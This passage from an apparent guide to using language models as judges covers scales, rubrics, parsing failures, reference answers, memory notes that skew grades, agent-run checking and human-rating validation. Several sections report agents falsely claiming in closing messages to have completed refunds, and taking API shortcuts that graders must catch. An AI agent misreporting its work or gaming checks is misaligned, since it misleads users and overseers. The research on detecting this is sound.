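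*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that judges agreed with experts more often in pairwise grading than when they marked single answers right or wrong. But every pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer, which made the choice easier, and the researchers warn against taking the result as evidence that either method is better.

A pointwise mark lets an evaluator set a threshold or follow one agent over time, as long as a 4 means the same thing each month. Per-criterion verdicts make that easier to check, because each one is a small claim that a person can compare with the transcript. They also show developers what to fix. But they cover only what the rubric's author thought of. An agent could meet all four criteria in the refund rubric while being heavily sarcastic, which a judge asked for an overall impression would probably notice.

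### The range of the scale

For a pointwise mark, the evaluator also has to choose a scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on every scale. Raters could use fractions on each scale, so the experiment tests the range of the numbers, not how many different marks are available.

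The table shows how closely the models' average mark matched the students' average, measured by an intraclass correlation. This statistic reaches 1 only if the marks are identical. If people give three answers marks of 1, 2 and 3 and the judge gives them 2, 3 and 4, the ordinary correlation is 1, but the intraclass correlation is 0.67.

| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six benchmarks together | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
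| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen (toxic language) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (open questions) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0 to 5 scale did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks, but 0 to 10 did best on MT-Bench, the benchmark closest to ordinary chatbot evaluation. Each benchmark had only 25 items, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The lead of 0 to 5 over 0 to 100 is also small compared with the differences between judges. On the 0 to 5 scale, GPT-4o reached 0.816 across all items and Mistral 7B 0.596. A team with no reason to prefer another scale can use 0 to 5, but would gain more from choosing a better judge.

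Li and colleagues also checked whether each model gave the same item equivalent marks on all three scales. For sentence similarity the models were nearly consistent. On MT-Bench, the models' agreement with themselves averaged 0.740, and Mistral 7B reached only 0.479. A team that marked outputs out of 5 last year therefore can't multiply those marks by 20 to compare them with this year's marks out of 100. It would have to score the old outputs again.

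### One criterion per turn

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) uses short true-or-false statements as criteria instead of scales. It tests agents on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or answering a clinic's email, in workspaces full of outdated and conflicting files. Code scores ten of the tasks. The other 90 have 721 criteria in total, of which 340 concern whether the work is correct and 381 whether the agent avoided a harmful or forbidden step.

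The judge is an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the 19 models under test. It opens the file or application that the tested agent left behind and rules on one criterion per turn. If it breaks the required format, it can receive up to two corrections. An attempt passes only if every criterion passes. If none fails but the judge finds one ambiguous, the attempt is "unresolved", which counts as not passing but is listed separately in the results. Only 11 of 84,600 attempts ended this way.

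In one task, an agent has to pick a restaurant for four people with allergies, a usual budget and a deadline, and name the exact files it used for the budget and timing. One restaurant has closed for a private party, and an available table at another is at the wrong branch. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed all nine criteria. Of the rest, 518 failed only because they didn't name every required source.

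The pass rate on this task is therefore 26 percent with the source criterion and would be 87 percent without it, so readers need to see the rubric to interpret the result. The criterion is legitimate because the user asked for the files. But its pass condition lists five records, and an agent that used and named only four would have followed the request and still failed. The grading results don't show which files each agent read, so we can't tell how often this happened.

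All-or-nothing passing also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge correctly recognises a satisfied criterion 98 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a perfect answer to a task with nine criteria passes only 83 percent of the time (0.98 to the ninth power). In a sample of 278 individual ShellBench verdicts, people agreed with the judge on 89.9 percent. On safety criteria, they confirmed 81 of its 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails. The sample of fails is small, but any one of the disputed fails would have failed a whole attempt. Koc and colleagues didn't compare the judge's whole-task results with human ones, which would show how far the errors add up.

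### Verdicts that the program cannot read

A program that reads a judge's reply can fail in the same ways as one that extracts an answer from any other model output. Sometimes the instructions contradict each other. The summary-rating prompt that Li and colleagues print asks for five named marks in JSON, then ends with an instruction to reply with only a single number. A judge that follows the last line gives one mark, which a program written to read five can't process. Some models can't keep to a format even when it is clear. Krumdick and colleagues dropped Gemma 2 2B as a judge for that reason, though they kept it as one of the models whose answers they graded.

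An unreadable verdict isn't evidence about the output. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 refund transcripts and returns 950 readable verdicts, 760 of them passes. The pass rate among the readable verdicts is 80 percent, but a program will report 76 percent if it counts the other 50 as fails and 81 percent if it counts them as passes. In pairwise judging, recording unreadable verdicts as ties makes two systems look more alike than they are.

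Leaving out the 50 gives the right answer only if they resemble the rest. They may not, because a long conversation is more likely to make the judge hit its output limit before it reaches a verdict, and long refund conversations are probably the ones that went badly. If one agent writes longer replies than another, the default also affects the comparison between them. Once the program has stored a default as an ordinary score, nobody can tell how many of the scores are defaults.

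ShellBench has a related problem with missing work. In 940 attempts every criterion failed, and the authors take this as a sign that the agent delivered no file at all. The data don't show whether the agent, its software or the computing infrastructure was responsible. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon failed a safety criterion in 20.6 percent of its attempts, but in only 15.8 percent when attempts that failed every criterion are excluded. The higher figure alone would lead a reader to overestimate the model's harmful steps.

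The program should save the judge's raw reply and, if it can't read the verdict, ask again up to a fixed number of times. The repeat request should correct only the format, and the program should never ask again because a readable verdict looks surprising. Replies that remain unreadable should get their own label, separate from a fail and from a verdict of "unclear". The report can then give the number of unreadable replies and the range of possible results, here 76 to 81 percent. If that range is wide enough to change a decision, people should score the missing cases.

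### Reference answers

The most direct guidance a person can give a judge is a correct answer. Krumdick and colleagues tested how much this helps. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, taking about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, collected answers from six models, and had three people mark each answer right or wrong.

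MT-Bench came with reference answers by GPT-4 for those 40 questions. Fifteen were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning, so the researchers corrected them. They then gave each judge a human reference, an answer the judge had written itself, or no reference.

Every judge agreed more with the experts when it had the human reference. A small model with the reference, such as Qwen 2.5 7B, could grade better than GPT-4o without one. On questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer, its agreement with the experts in pairwise grading fell from a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 to 0.16 when its own answer replaced the human reference. A judge can't detect its own mistake when the reference contains the same mistake.

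The researchers also tested deliberately wrong references. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement was 0.69 when the judge was given the human references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the wrong ones. Unchecked model-written references can therefore do harm even when most of them are right.

The professionals marked the answers using the same reference solutions as the judge, so some of the gain may come from both following the same document. This matters little for an accounting question with one correct figure, but more when several answers are good. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found that a reference summary led the judge to mark correct sentences as wrong, though the effect was weak and statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. It recommends giving the judge a reference when that reference contains the only acceptable answer, and leaving it out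 when it is one of many good outputs. In line with the second recommendation, ShellBench's judge never sees the reference restaurant note that comes with the task.

Even when a question has a single official answer, the judge needs instructions on how complete a reply must be. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a judge with human raters on legal questions. They agreed on 88.3 percent of the answers, but the judge rejected 15 percent of those that people accepted, often because an answer left out some detail, even though it was consistent with the official one. One sentence in the prompt stating which omissions are acceptable might prevent many of these errors.

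### Where experts draw the line

For most open tasks, experts supply a written standard instead of an answer, and that standard can leave the hardest decision open. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives an example from the Thai bar exam. A candidate reached the right conclusion and reasoned about good faith, but didn't cite the section of the law that decides the case. Three human examiners gave the answer 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave it 1 explained that the missing section was decisive. Three language models gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6, and placed it in a band for correct answers with acceptable reasoning.

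The models' marks are close to the examiners' average of 5.3, but that average matches no examiner's view, since one thought the omission nearly fatal and the others thought it minor. Further instructions could make a judge agree with either side, but the examiners would first have to settle which side is right.

Scored examples can show where people draw such lines. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) has a language model write small programs that grade how relevant a passage is to a search topic. Giving the model 16 human-labelled passages per topic raised agreement with human assessors by 0.096 to 0.166 on a scale where 1 is perfect. More than half of the gain came from the first four passages, one for each grade. The paper says this is probably because the written guidelines didn't specify where one grade ends and the next begins. The same labels also improved ordinary model judges,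 and the choice of passages mattered more than their number.

For the refund rubric, this suggests choosing a few borderline transcripts, such as one where the agent gives a vague date and one where it gives a wrong date and corrects it later. Examples don't guarantee that the judge will agree with human raters. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, the judge had three scored examples and still gave answers an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while people gave 1.24. Its kappa with the human raters was 0.144, barely above chance. The experiment didn't test the judge without examples, so they may have helped a little, but they clearly didn't teach it the raters' standard.

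### Criteria that change as people read

The retailer's standard may also change as people apply it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but reading the outputs helps them work out what their criteria are. In the refund example, the unclear verdict on repetition came up only because somebody applied the rubric to a real case.

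Suppose a rater reaches the fortieth transcript, sees an agent blame the customer for breaking the kettle, and adds a criterion for this because the rubric has none. The first 39 transcripts were scored without that criterion, so someone needs to go back over them. Otherwise, differences between agents' scores could partly reflect when the rater read their transcripts.

This kind of change usually improves a rubric, since nobody can foresee every way for a refund to go wrong. Evaluators need to number each version of the rubric, record which version produced each score, and score all the transcripts with the final version. They also need to test the final version on fresh transcripts, as with the corrected ASCEND grader.

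Revising a prompt can also have side effects. Commey tested small changes to the prompts of ordinary applications and found that adding generic rules cut Qwen 2.5 7B's score on questions about supplied documents from 26 of 30 to 9. Judge prompts are open to the same risk, though the prompts tested weren't judge prompts. After every edit, the evaluator should rerun the judge on a fixed set of transcripts and read the verdicts that changed.

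Having a model draft the criteria saves time, but people may then approve the draft without much thought. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay from the University of New Hampshire, calls this the rubber-stamping trap. A companion essay, *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, proposes the reverse order, in which people write the first criteria and a model generalises them. This order ensures that the criteria start from something a person cared about, but the essay presents it as a promising direction, not a tested method.

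### Notes that changed the grades

A judge can receive guidance that nobody meant to give. Many AI systems now keep notes about a user between sessions and load them automatically. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, November 2026) tested how such notes affect later judgments.

In some earlier sessions, a user described a setback, such as a failed exam, caused by feedback that had let errors through, and complained of being reassured when they needed correction. In others, a user shared a painful event and asked for kindness. Five Claude models each wrote notes about these conversations. In a new session, each model graded 1,000 solutions to olympiad problems with its notes in the prompt. The prompt presented each solution as the user's own work. The researchers scored the grades Incorrect, Partial, Almost and Correct as 0 to 3.

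After the complaints about lax feedback, all five models gave lower grades to strong proofs. The average drop was largest for Opus 4.8, at 0.206 of a grade, followed by Sonnet 4.6, at 0.199. A drop of 0.2 is equivalent to one strong proof in five losing a full grade. The models also marked down fully correct proofs, so the complaints did more than correct leniency. After the requests for kindness, Opus 4.7 raised its grades for flawed proofs by 0.184 and Opus 4.8 by 0.111, while the other three models did not raise theirs.

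The effect persisted in a second version of the test, where the models graded from 0 to 7 with a reference solution and a rubric. A good rubric therefore doesn't cancel out the effect of other text in the prompt. About 92 percent of the notes from the first kind of session contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work, and such a note acts as an extra criterion that no one reviewed.

In the experiment, the judge has notes about the user whose work it grades, which makes the task more personal than most evaluations. Even so, an evaluator should run the judge in a fresh session with memory switched off, and save the complete prompt so that others can see everything it contained.

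The results also show that deliberate guidance can make judgments worse. An instruction to "be rigorous" harmed the judging of strong proofs, which an evaluator who tested it only on flawed proofs would have missed. The notes on rigour did even more harm when the same models reviewed 40 sound arguments. Without notes, the models asserted a flaw in at most 4 percent of them, but with the notes on rigour, Sonnet 5 did so in 64.5 percent.

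When a reply reached its length limit before giving a grade, Liang and colleagues asked again with a larger limit. In a separate test on poems, Fable 5 refused to vote 14 times, and they counted these refusals as abstentions.

### Whether the guidance improves the judge

After someone adds guidance, the judge usually agrees more with that person. This agreement alone can't show whether the guidance corrected a real error or only moved the judge's verdicts closer to that person's taste.

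Suppose the retailer's support manager adds a rule that every good refund conversation contains an apology. Before the rule, the judge agrees with the manager on 80 of 100 transcripts; afterwards, it agrees on 92. A second expert scores the same transcripts without seeing the rule or the manager's labels, and the judge's agreement with this expert falls from 81 to 79. The judge has picked up a preference from the rule that the second expert doesn't share. If agreement with both had risen to about 90, the rule would probably have described something they both already recognised as good service.

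*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) uses a second expert in a similar way. One expert labelled 320 responses using the same written codebook that was in the judge's prompt, and another labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. On one of the codebook's distinctions, kappa was 0.52 between the judge and the first expert, and 0.54 between the two experts. Improving the judge would hardly help there, because the distinction itself is hard to apply. But both experts worked from the codebook, so even perfect agreement would show only that people can follow it, not that it describes the right thing.

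It also matters who wrote the labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that people supplied the reference labels for only 15 of its 54 sets of tests. A model that the researchers had calibrated against people labelled the other 39, so guidance that raises agreement on those sets brings the judge closer to another model.

Examples with a known result avoid the problem, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, gives its judges three control essays for each case. The first is the reference solution, which should score near the top. The second is the reference solution to a different case, which is good legal writing about the wrong facts. The third only repeats the facts of the case. If new guidance raises the score of the second essay, the judge has started to reward legal style.

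The retailer can build similar controls from transcripts that people agree are good. Someone changes the refund date in one copy so that it contradicts the policy, and removes the apology from another while leaving the facts correct. With useful guidance, the judge fails the first copy on the policy criterion and passes the second. The manager's rule would fail the second copy, so the retailer would need to find out whether customers mind a missing apology. It may be able to tell from its records, which show which customers wrote again about the same refund.

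## Refereeing conversations, games and agent runs

A judge scoring a refund conversation has to follow two parties over many turns. The customer may be mistaken or lying. The agent calls tools whose results the customer never sees, and it can report work it hasn't done. Its last message may read the same whether it followed the retailer's procedure or skipped part of it.

### A good reply after a bad run

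*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured how much of this a judge misses. The test used a simulated support desk with a written procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, refund the authorised amount or escalate, and reply. A script that follows the procedure produced 100 correct runs. Mohammadi then made 300 faulty runs by planting a single fault in a correct run, such as a refund without the eligibility check. Four of the six fault types leave the final reply unchanged.

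One judge, running on Qwen 2.5 14B, received only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged 61 percent of the faulty runs and 33 percent of the correct ones. At those rates, if 5 percent of real runs were faulty, only 9 percent of its flags would be right. On the four types of fault that don't change the reply, it flagged between 34 and 76 percent of runs. Mohammadi could pair 151 of these runs with the correct runs they came from, and both runs in every pair got the same verdict because the judge had received identical text. Its verdicts on these four types therefore depended on the kind of request, not on whether the run was faulty.

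Mohammadi then gave the same model every step and told it to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults of those four types and none of the 100 correct runs. It was much worse at checking the reply, flagging only 9 of the 50 runs in which the agent had added an invented promise to the customer. The retailer would probably do better to ask about the steps and the reply separately. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, also saw every step and flagged 99 percent of the faulty runs, but it flagged all 100 correct ones too. A detection rate therefore means little unless the judge has also scored the correct version of each run.

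Planted faults are more clear-cut than real ones. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied failures that agents produced on their own in tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks scored from the final state of a database. Agents failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs. In 616 of those failures, the agent claimed in its closing message to have completed an action, such as a refund, that hadn't taken place.

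Advani had five models read whole runs and judge whether the agent had completed the task, and measured how often a judge found a random false claim more suspicious than a random real success. Guessing would score 50 percent, and no judge got above 65 percent with any prompt, even one that included the full task specification. The judges' completion scores were 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a run contained phrases such as "successfully", whether or not the agent had completed the task. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

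One prompt told the judges to go through the run turn by turn, an approach that had worked so well on Mohammadi's faults. The difference may be that a planted fault breaks a written procedure at one visible step. In a real failure, the agent may have changed the wrong record or left something out, so the judge has to work out what the database should contain.

It is usually easier to check an agent's work by reading the database than by using a model judge. For *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in ordinary software, people graded 120 finished runs. Code that read the application's state agreed with them on 113 runs, and a model judge agreed on 95. The judge often saw only part of a terminal window and had to infer the rest. It agreed with people on 92.2 percent of the individual checks, but its errors added up over whole tasks, as they can in ShellBench.

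Evaluating a team of agents also requires working out who did what. In *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025), a language model followed teams of agents as they worked, logged each milestone and recorded which agents had contributed to it. A model also rated the agents' communication and planning. In a Minecraft building task, a team running on Llama 3.1 70B built almost nothing and got 0.21 for the task, which code scored, but the judge model gave it 75 for coordination.

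### Graders with separate jobs

Several benchmarks split the grading so that each grader does only what it does well. *LifeVal* (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, has 169 tasks that people would pay an assistant to do, such as managing their finances or finding childcare. The agent works on simulated websites and accounts. Afterwards, a judge receives the request, the rubric, the relevant parts of the user's history, the agent's reply, any files it made, and a list of what changed in the simulated systems between start and finish. The judge may give credit only for actions the agent completed.

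A list of changes doesn't show how the agent made them. An agent might skip the website's forms and write to the site's internal programming interface, which a real site would be unlikely to leave open. The right record would then exist even though the agent hadn't shown that it could do the task. LifeVal therefore runs a second grader that looks only for such shortcuts, and any run in which it finds one scores 0.

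Both graders run on GPT-5.6, one of the models under test. To check the main grader, 17 people graded 30 runs by GPT-5.5. Their average grade was 83.6 percent and the grader's was 84.2, with a correlation of 0.864 across the runs. The agreement is good, but the check covered few runs and only one model, so it can't show whether the grader favours some models over others. It also covered only the rubric grades. The second grader's errors could matter more, because each one reduces a run's whole score to zero. If it wrongly zeroed 2 percent of the runs of an agent averaging 84 percent, the average would fall by about 1.7 points.

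*MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) divides the work further. It tests the language model inside a telephone agent, using text only, in 490 scenarios and seven languages. Another model follows a private brief to play the person on the other end of the call, and a programmed backend answers the agent's tool calls according to the values the agent sends. In one scenario, the agent rings a dairy farmer who has no milk to sell because a cow is ill. The backend records the reason only if the agent sends the right collection centre, the evening shift and the category for cattle health.

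After the call, code checks which tools the agent used, with what values and in what order. One judge then decides what code can't check, such as whether the caller consented and whether the agent's spoken claims match what the tools returned. A second judge rates how the call went for the caller, without seeing the goal or any task result. The judges are separate because a fluent call might sway the verdict on the task, and knowing that the task failed might lower the rating of the call.

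Both judges must cite the number of a message or tool event for every verdict that applies, and code checks that the item exists. A judge that says the agent broke a rule must also quote the rule word for word from the agent's instructions. If the output fails these checks, the judge gets one more try, and the program discards the verdict if that also fails. This rules out invented evidence, but a judge can still cite a real message and misread it.

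To test whether the judges misread calls, Mishra and colleagues made nine pairs of calls that differed in one behaviour, such as a missing consent or a false claim of success, and had the judges score each call three times. The task graders gave the expected label every time, and the conversation judge lowered the correct rating in all five of its pairs. But 5 of the 12 conversation ratings that should have stayed the same also changed. The researchers haven't yet compared the judges with human raters who don't know which model made the call.

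Scoring the task and the conversation separately shows differences that a single score would hide. Six of the seven models tested chose the right tool at rates within 6.4 points of one another, but their overall scores ranged from 49.5 to 73.9. GPT-5.2's task score was 62.9, about the same as two other models', while its conversation score was 44.9. It said nothing to the caller during 2,672 of its 2,765 tool calls.

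### Finding the flawed turn

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge picks the better of two conversations for the right reason. Each test has two conversations about the same document, one of which has a single flaw planted in one turn. There are seven kinds of flaw, such as contradicting an earlier answer, forgetting an instruction or inventing something the document doesn't contain. To get credit, the judge must correctly name the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the kind of flaw. A judge that guessed would name the better conversation half the time, but would name both the better conversation and the kind of flaw only one time in 14.

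A model writes the two conversations separately, because if one were a copy of the other with a line changed, a judge could find the flaw just by comparing them. The user raises the same difficulty in both. If the flaw is an invented answer, for example, both users ask something the document can't answer, and the better assistant says so.

GPT-5.5 generated 1,200 pairs on machine learning, biomedicine and finance, and also checked them. After automatic checks and the removal of pairs on which all judges did equally well or badly, 703 remained. The researchers read 120 of these and found 17 ambiguous or mislabelled, mostly among the hardest. They removed those 17, then the hardest 5 percent of the rest, leaving 652. Some of the apparent mistakes that strong judges make on hard pairs are therefore probably labelling errors.

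The 21 judges' ratings range from 762 for OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b to 1959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They work like chess ratings, with the conversation pairs as opponents. If GPT-5.5, second at 1867, has an even chance of judging a pair correctly, Gemini has about a 63 percent chance. The weakest judges tended to overuse the label "evasion", applying it up to 41.6 percentage points more often than evasion occurred. A developer who used such a judge's explanations to decide what to fix would often work on the wrong fault.

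The ranking also depended on which model wrote the test. When Tang and colleagues had Opus 4.7 write the conversations instead, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges kept almost the same order, and Gemini stayed first. Anyone using such a test to choose a judge should ignore the rank of the model that wrote it. Tang and colleagues also tried four rewritten prompts on Opus 4.7, but none made it as good a judge as the older Opus 4.6, so changing the judge may help more than revising the prompt further.

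### Rulings that change the game

All of these judges read a finished record, whereas a referee's ruling becomes part of it.

In a game of *Call of Cthulhu*, a player's character might try to leap from a wet roof to a balcony, get into a house and steal a letter. The rules require a dice roll for the leap, which this character would fail 60 percent of the time, but the referee lets it succeed without one. The character finds the letter, blackmails the owner and wins the game. The next nineteen rulings may all be correct, and a judge who marked the referee afterwards would count one error in twenty. But in six games out of ten, the character should have fallen into the courtyard, and none of the later events should have happened. Correcting the ruling afterwards doesn't repair the result, because nobody knows what the player would have done after the fall.

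This also makes referees hard to compare. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) studied them in a policy exercise about an AI security incident. Players state an action and its chance of success, and the referee turns that into a number that a 20-sided die has to reach. Epstein took 378 actions from nine games, kept the dice rolls fixed and had each referee rule on the same actions. If whole games had been replayed under different referees, they would have diverged, and nobody could have traced a difference in the fifth turn to a particular ruling.

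In one case, the player claimed a 60 percent chance and the die showed 10. The exercise's rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could set its own target, chose 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

When Opus 5 ruled on the same actions twice, 15.9 percent of the outcomes changed if it set its own targets, compared with 2.9 percent if it started from the rulebook's number and could only adjust it. For Gemini, the figures were 13.5 and 6.1 percent. A model referee should probably start from a written rule wherever there is one. A fully programmed referee, like the game master in clembench, doesn't vary at all, but it needs rules that someone can write as code.

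Most of these changes don't show in the total number of successes. Ruling freely, Opus changed 47 outcomes compared with the rulebook, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 280. The exercise's conclusions were less stable. One depended on 15 rulings, and the number of games supporting it changed every time a referee ruled again. Another depended on 190 rulings, and the number of games supporting it fell by one in one repeat. Epstein suggests counting the rulings behind each conclusion before arguing about which model should make them. The exercise has no correct answers, so these results concern the referees' reliability, not their validity.

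### Talking a referee out of a dice roll

Chen and colleagues tested single rulings that have a correct answer. The referee receives the player's statement and a description of the situation, labelled "objective reality" in the prompt. It should call for a dice roll only if the situation involves real risk or difficulty.

In one test, a player's character tries to jump from rain-slick roof tiles across a wide gap to a teahouse balcony. The player describes the jump in four ways. The first says only that the character takes a run and tries it. The second adds that the character is an imperial scout used to rooftop chases. The third argues that surface tension on the wet tiles lets the character jump twice as far. The fourth leaves out the danger and states that the jump succeeds. All four need a dice roll because the tiles are equally slippery each time.

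Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) each wrote 1,792 tests, or 5,376 in all. The tests cover 16 skills and four settings, including 1920s cities and ancient China. A roll was necessary in 4,608 and unnecessary in 768. An experienced game master and a long-time player reviewed and corrected the tests, a second game master independently reviewed all of them, and a third game master checked a random 10%. The researchers left out social skills such as persuasion because game masters disagree too much about when those need a roll.

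The table shows how often the 22 models, on average, granted a success when the rules required a roll.

| Player's statement | Rolls wrongly skipped |
|---|---|
| Plain | 3.63% |
| Leaves out the risk | 6.78% |
| Claims expertise | 9.58% |
| Adds a plausible but irrelevant argument | 17.05% |
| All four together | 9.26% |

GPT-5.4 did worst with the irrelevant arguments and skipped 43.14 percent of the rolls, compared with 8.33 percent for plain statements. If a game has ten risky actions and the errors are independent, an average referee would grant at least one unearned success in 31 percent of games when the player makes plain statements and in 85 percent when the player argues every time.

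The opposite error, demanding a roll for a harmless action, averaged 0.08 percent, or less than one error per model in 768 tests. The models clearly lean towards leniency here, but this control set is small and easy. Its 192 distinct situations all involve physical or investigative skills and were meant to carry no risk. A referee that demanded too many rolls in borderline cases would still score almost perfectly on this set.

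Newer models weren't reliably better. Counting both kinds of error, GPT-5 failed 14.34 percent of the tests, GPT-5.4 failed 18.17 percent and GPT-5.5 failed 7.18 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 3.39 percent, Sonnet 4.6 failed 4.80 percent and Sonnet 5 failed 3.11 percent. DeepSeek V3.2 had the lowest failure rate, at 2.47 percent, while the later V4 Pro failed 10.57 percent. The two models built for extended reasoning did no better than the others, though two models are too few to settle the question. Because a newer version can do worse, a team should test each one before switching to it.

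These numbers depend heavily on which model wrote the tests. Models failed 17.00 percent of the time on Gemini's tests and 2.11 percent on GPT's. Part of that gap comes from the situations, because Gemini's plain statements also caused many more errors than GPT's (6.71 percent against 0.34). Argument length doesn't explain the gap, since Claude wrote by far the longest arguments. With different test writers, the 17.05 percent could have been much higher or lower. The rise from plain to argued statements is firmer evidence, because the situation stays the same and only the player's words change.

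When the model correctly called for a roll, it named the wrong skill 5.64 percent of the time, which can change the character's odds. Each test is also a single ruling on a short summary, whereas a real player who is told to roll can come back with a better argument. Chen and colleagues think the weakness matters wherever a model has to enforce fixed rules on persuasive users, which would include the retailer's identity check, but they tested only the game.

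### Adding a critic

Only the player argues in those tests, but in a debate a second model can point out flaws in the argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether this helps a judge that is weaker than the model it assesses.

A strong model solves a problem and argues for its answer, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. In the baseline, the judge sees only that side. In the debate, the strong model also plays a critic, which reads the answer, decides whether it agrees and argues for its own view. Each side then makes one more statement. The problems are 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers a program can check.

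The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identified right answers and how well it identified wrong ones, so a judge that accepted everything would score badly. They also checked how often the judge had reached its correct verdicts by working through the problem itself instead of repeating its input.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself, without critic | Judge checked for itself, with critic |
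|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. A simpler prompt for the judge improved the baseline and shrank the first gain in the table to 7.3 points. Where debate helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected almost no additional right ones.

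In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong, so it could add little. The judge also checked less when it had a critic. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't separate these two possible causes from each other or from the models' general ability, and they present the pattern as a hypothesis. But a team can test for both on a sample with known answers before adding a critic.

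Removing the second round of speeches didn't measurably change the judge's scores, so a single critique provided nearly all the benefit of the debate. On the programming tasks, giving the judge a second solver that argued for its own answer didn't help as much as the debate did, which suggests that the gain came from the independent check rather than the extra computation.

Code and puzzles have answers a judge can verify, so it is unclear how much a critic would help with a customer's complaint or a player's disputed leap across a roof. A critic could argue for the dice roll when the player argues against it, but neither study tried this. The critic in these debates could agree with the answer, but one that had to object every time might lead a referee to demand rolls for harmless actions, an error that Chen and colleagues almost never saw.

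## Testing a judge against human ratings

There is no unit test for whether the agent handled a refund conversation well. To find out how often a judge is right, the retailer has to compare the judge's verdicts with human ratings, and the quality of those ratings limits what the comparison can show.

### Collecting the ratings

The retailer might draw 200 transcripts and ask three experienced support staff to score each one separately against the rubric, using the same material as the judge. It would measure how closely the three agree with one another before comparing the judge with them. If the raters agree on very little, no judge can match all of them, and the rubric probably needs more work.

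The raters shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. When Zheng and colleagues collected ratings for MT-Bench, they showed people GPT-4's verdict whenever it differed from theirs. People called GPT-4's verdict reasonable in 75 percent of these cases and were willing to change their own in 34 percent. Some of the changes may have corrected mistakes. But if a rater and a judge disagree on 20 of 100 transcripts and the rater switches to the judge's verdict on a third of those 20, agreement rises from 80 to about 87 percent without any improvement in the judge.

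The choice of test items also affects the agreement rate. In the same study, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70 percent of the time when the two models were close in quality, and nearly 100 percent when one was far better. A team choosing between two similar versions of an agent should therefore test the judge on pairs of outputs from similar agents.

A random sample may also contain too few bad transcripts to measure specificity precisely. If 90 percent of refund conversations are good, 100 transcripts include about 10 bad ones. A judge that rejects 7 of the 10 has a measured specificity of 70 percent, but the true figure could plausibly be between 35 and 93 percent. With 50 bad transcripts, of which the judge rejects 35, the range narrows to between 55 and 82 percent. The retailer could find more bad transcripts by adding conversations where the customer wrote again afterward, as long as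 it adjusts for these additions when calculating overall figures.

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) built their sample in a similar way in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*. Ten physicians rated answers from five language models to questions that German medical students use for exam practice. The researchers expected more errors on questions where no model had reproduced the reference answer word for word, so they drew 80 percent of the 3,800 questions from that group.

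When expert time is scarce, models other than the judge can help choose which items the experts label. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) has several models score every item, then draws 20 random subsets. People label the subset on which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. In tests on 15 datasets, this method needed 32.5 percent fewer human labels than random selection. It relies on the judge disagreeing with other models in ways that resemble how it disagrees with people, so it could miss a weakness that all the models share.

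### Agreement and kappa

Exact agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Two raters who both pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the transcripts. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

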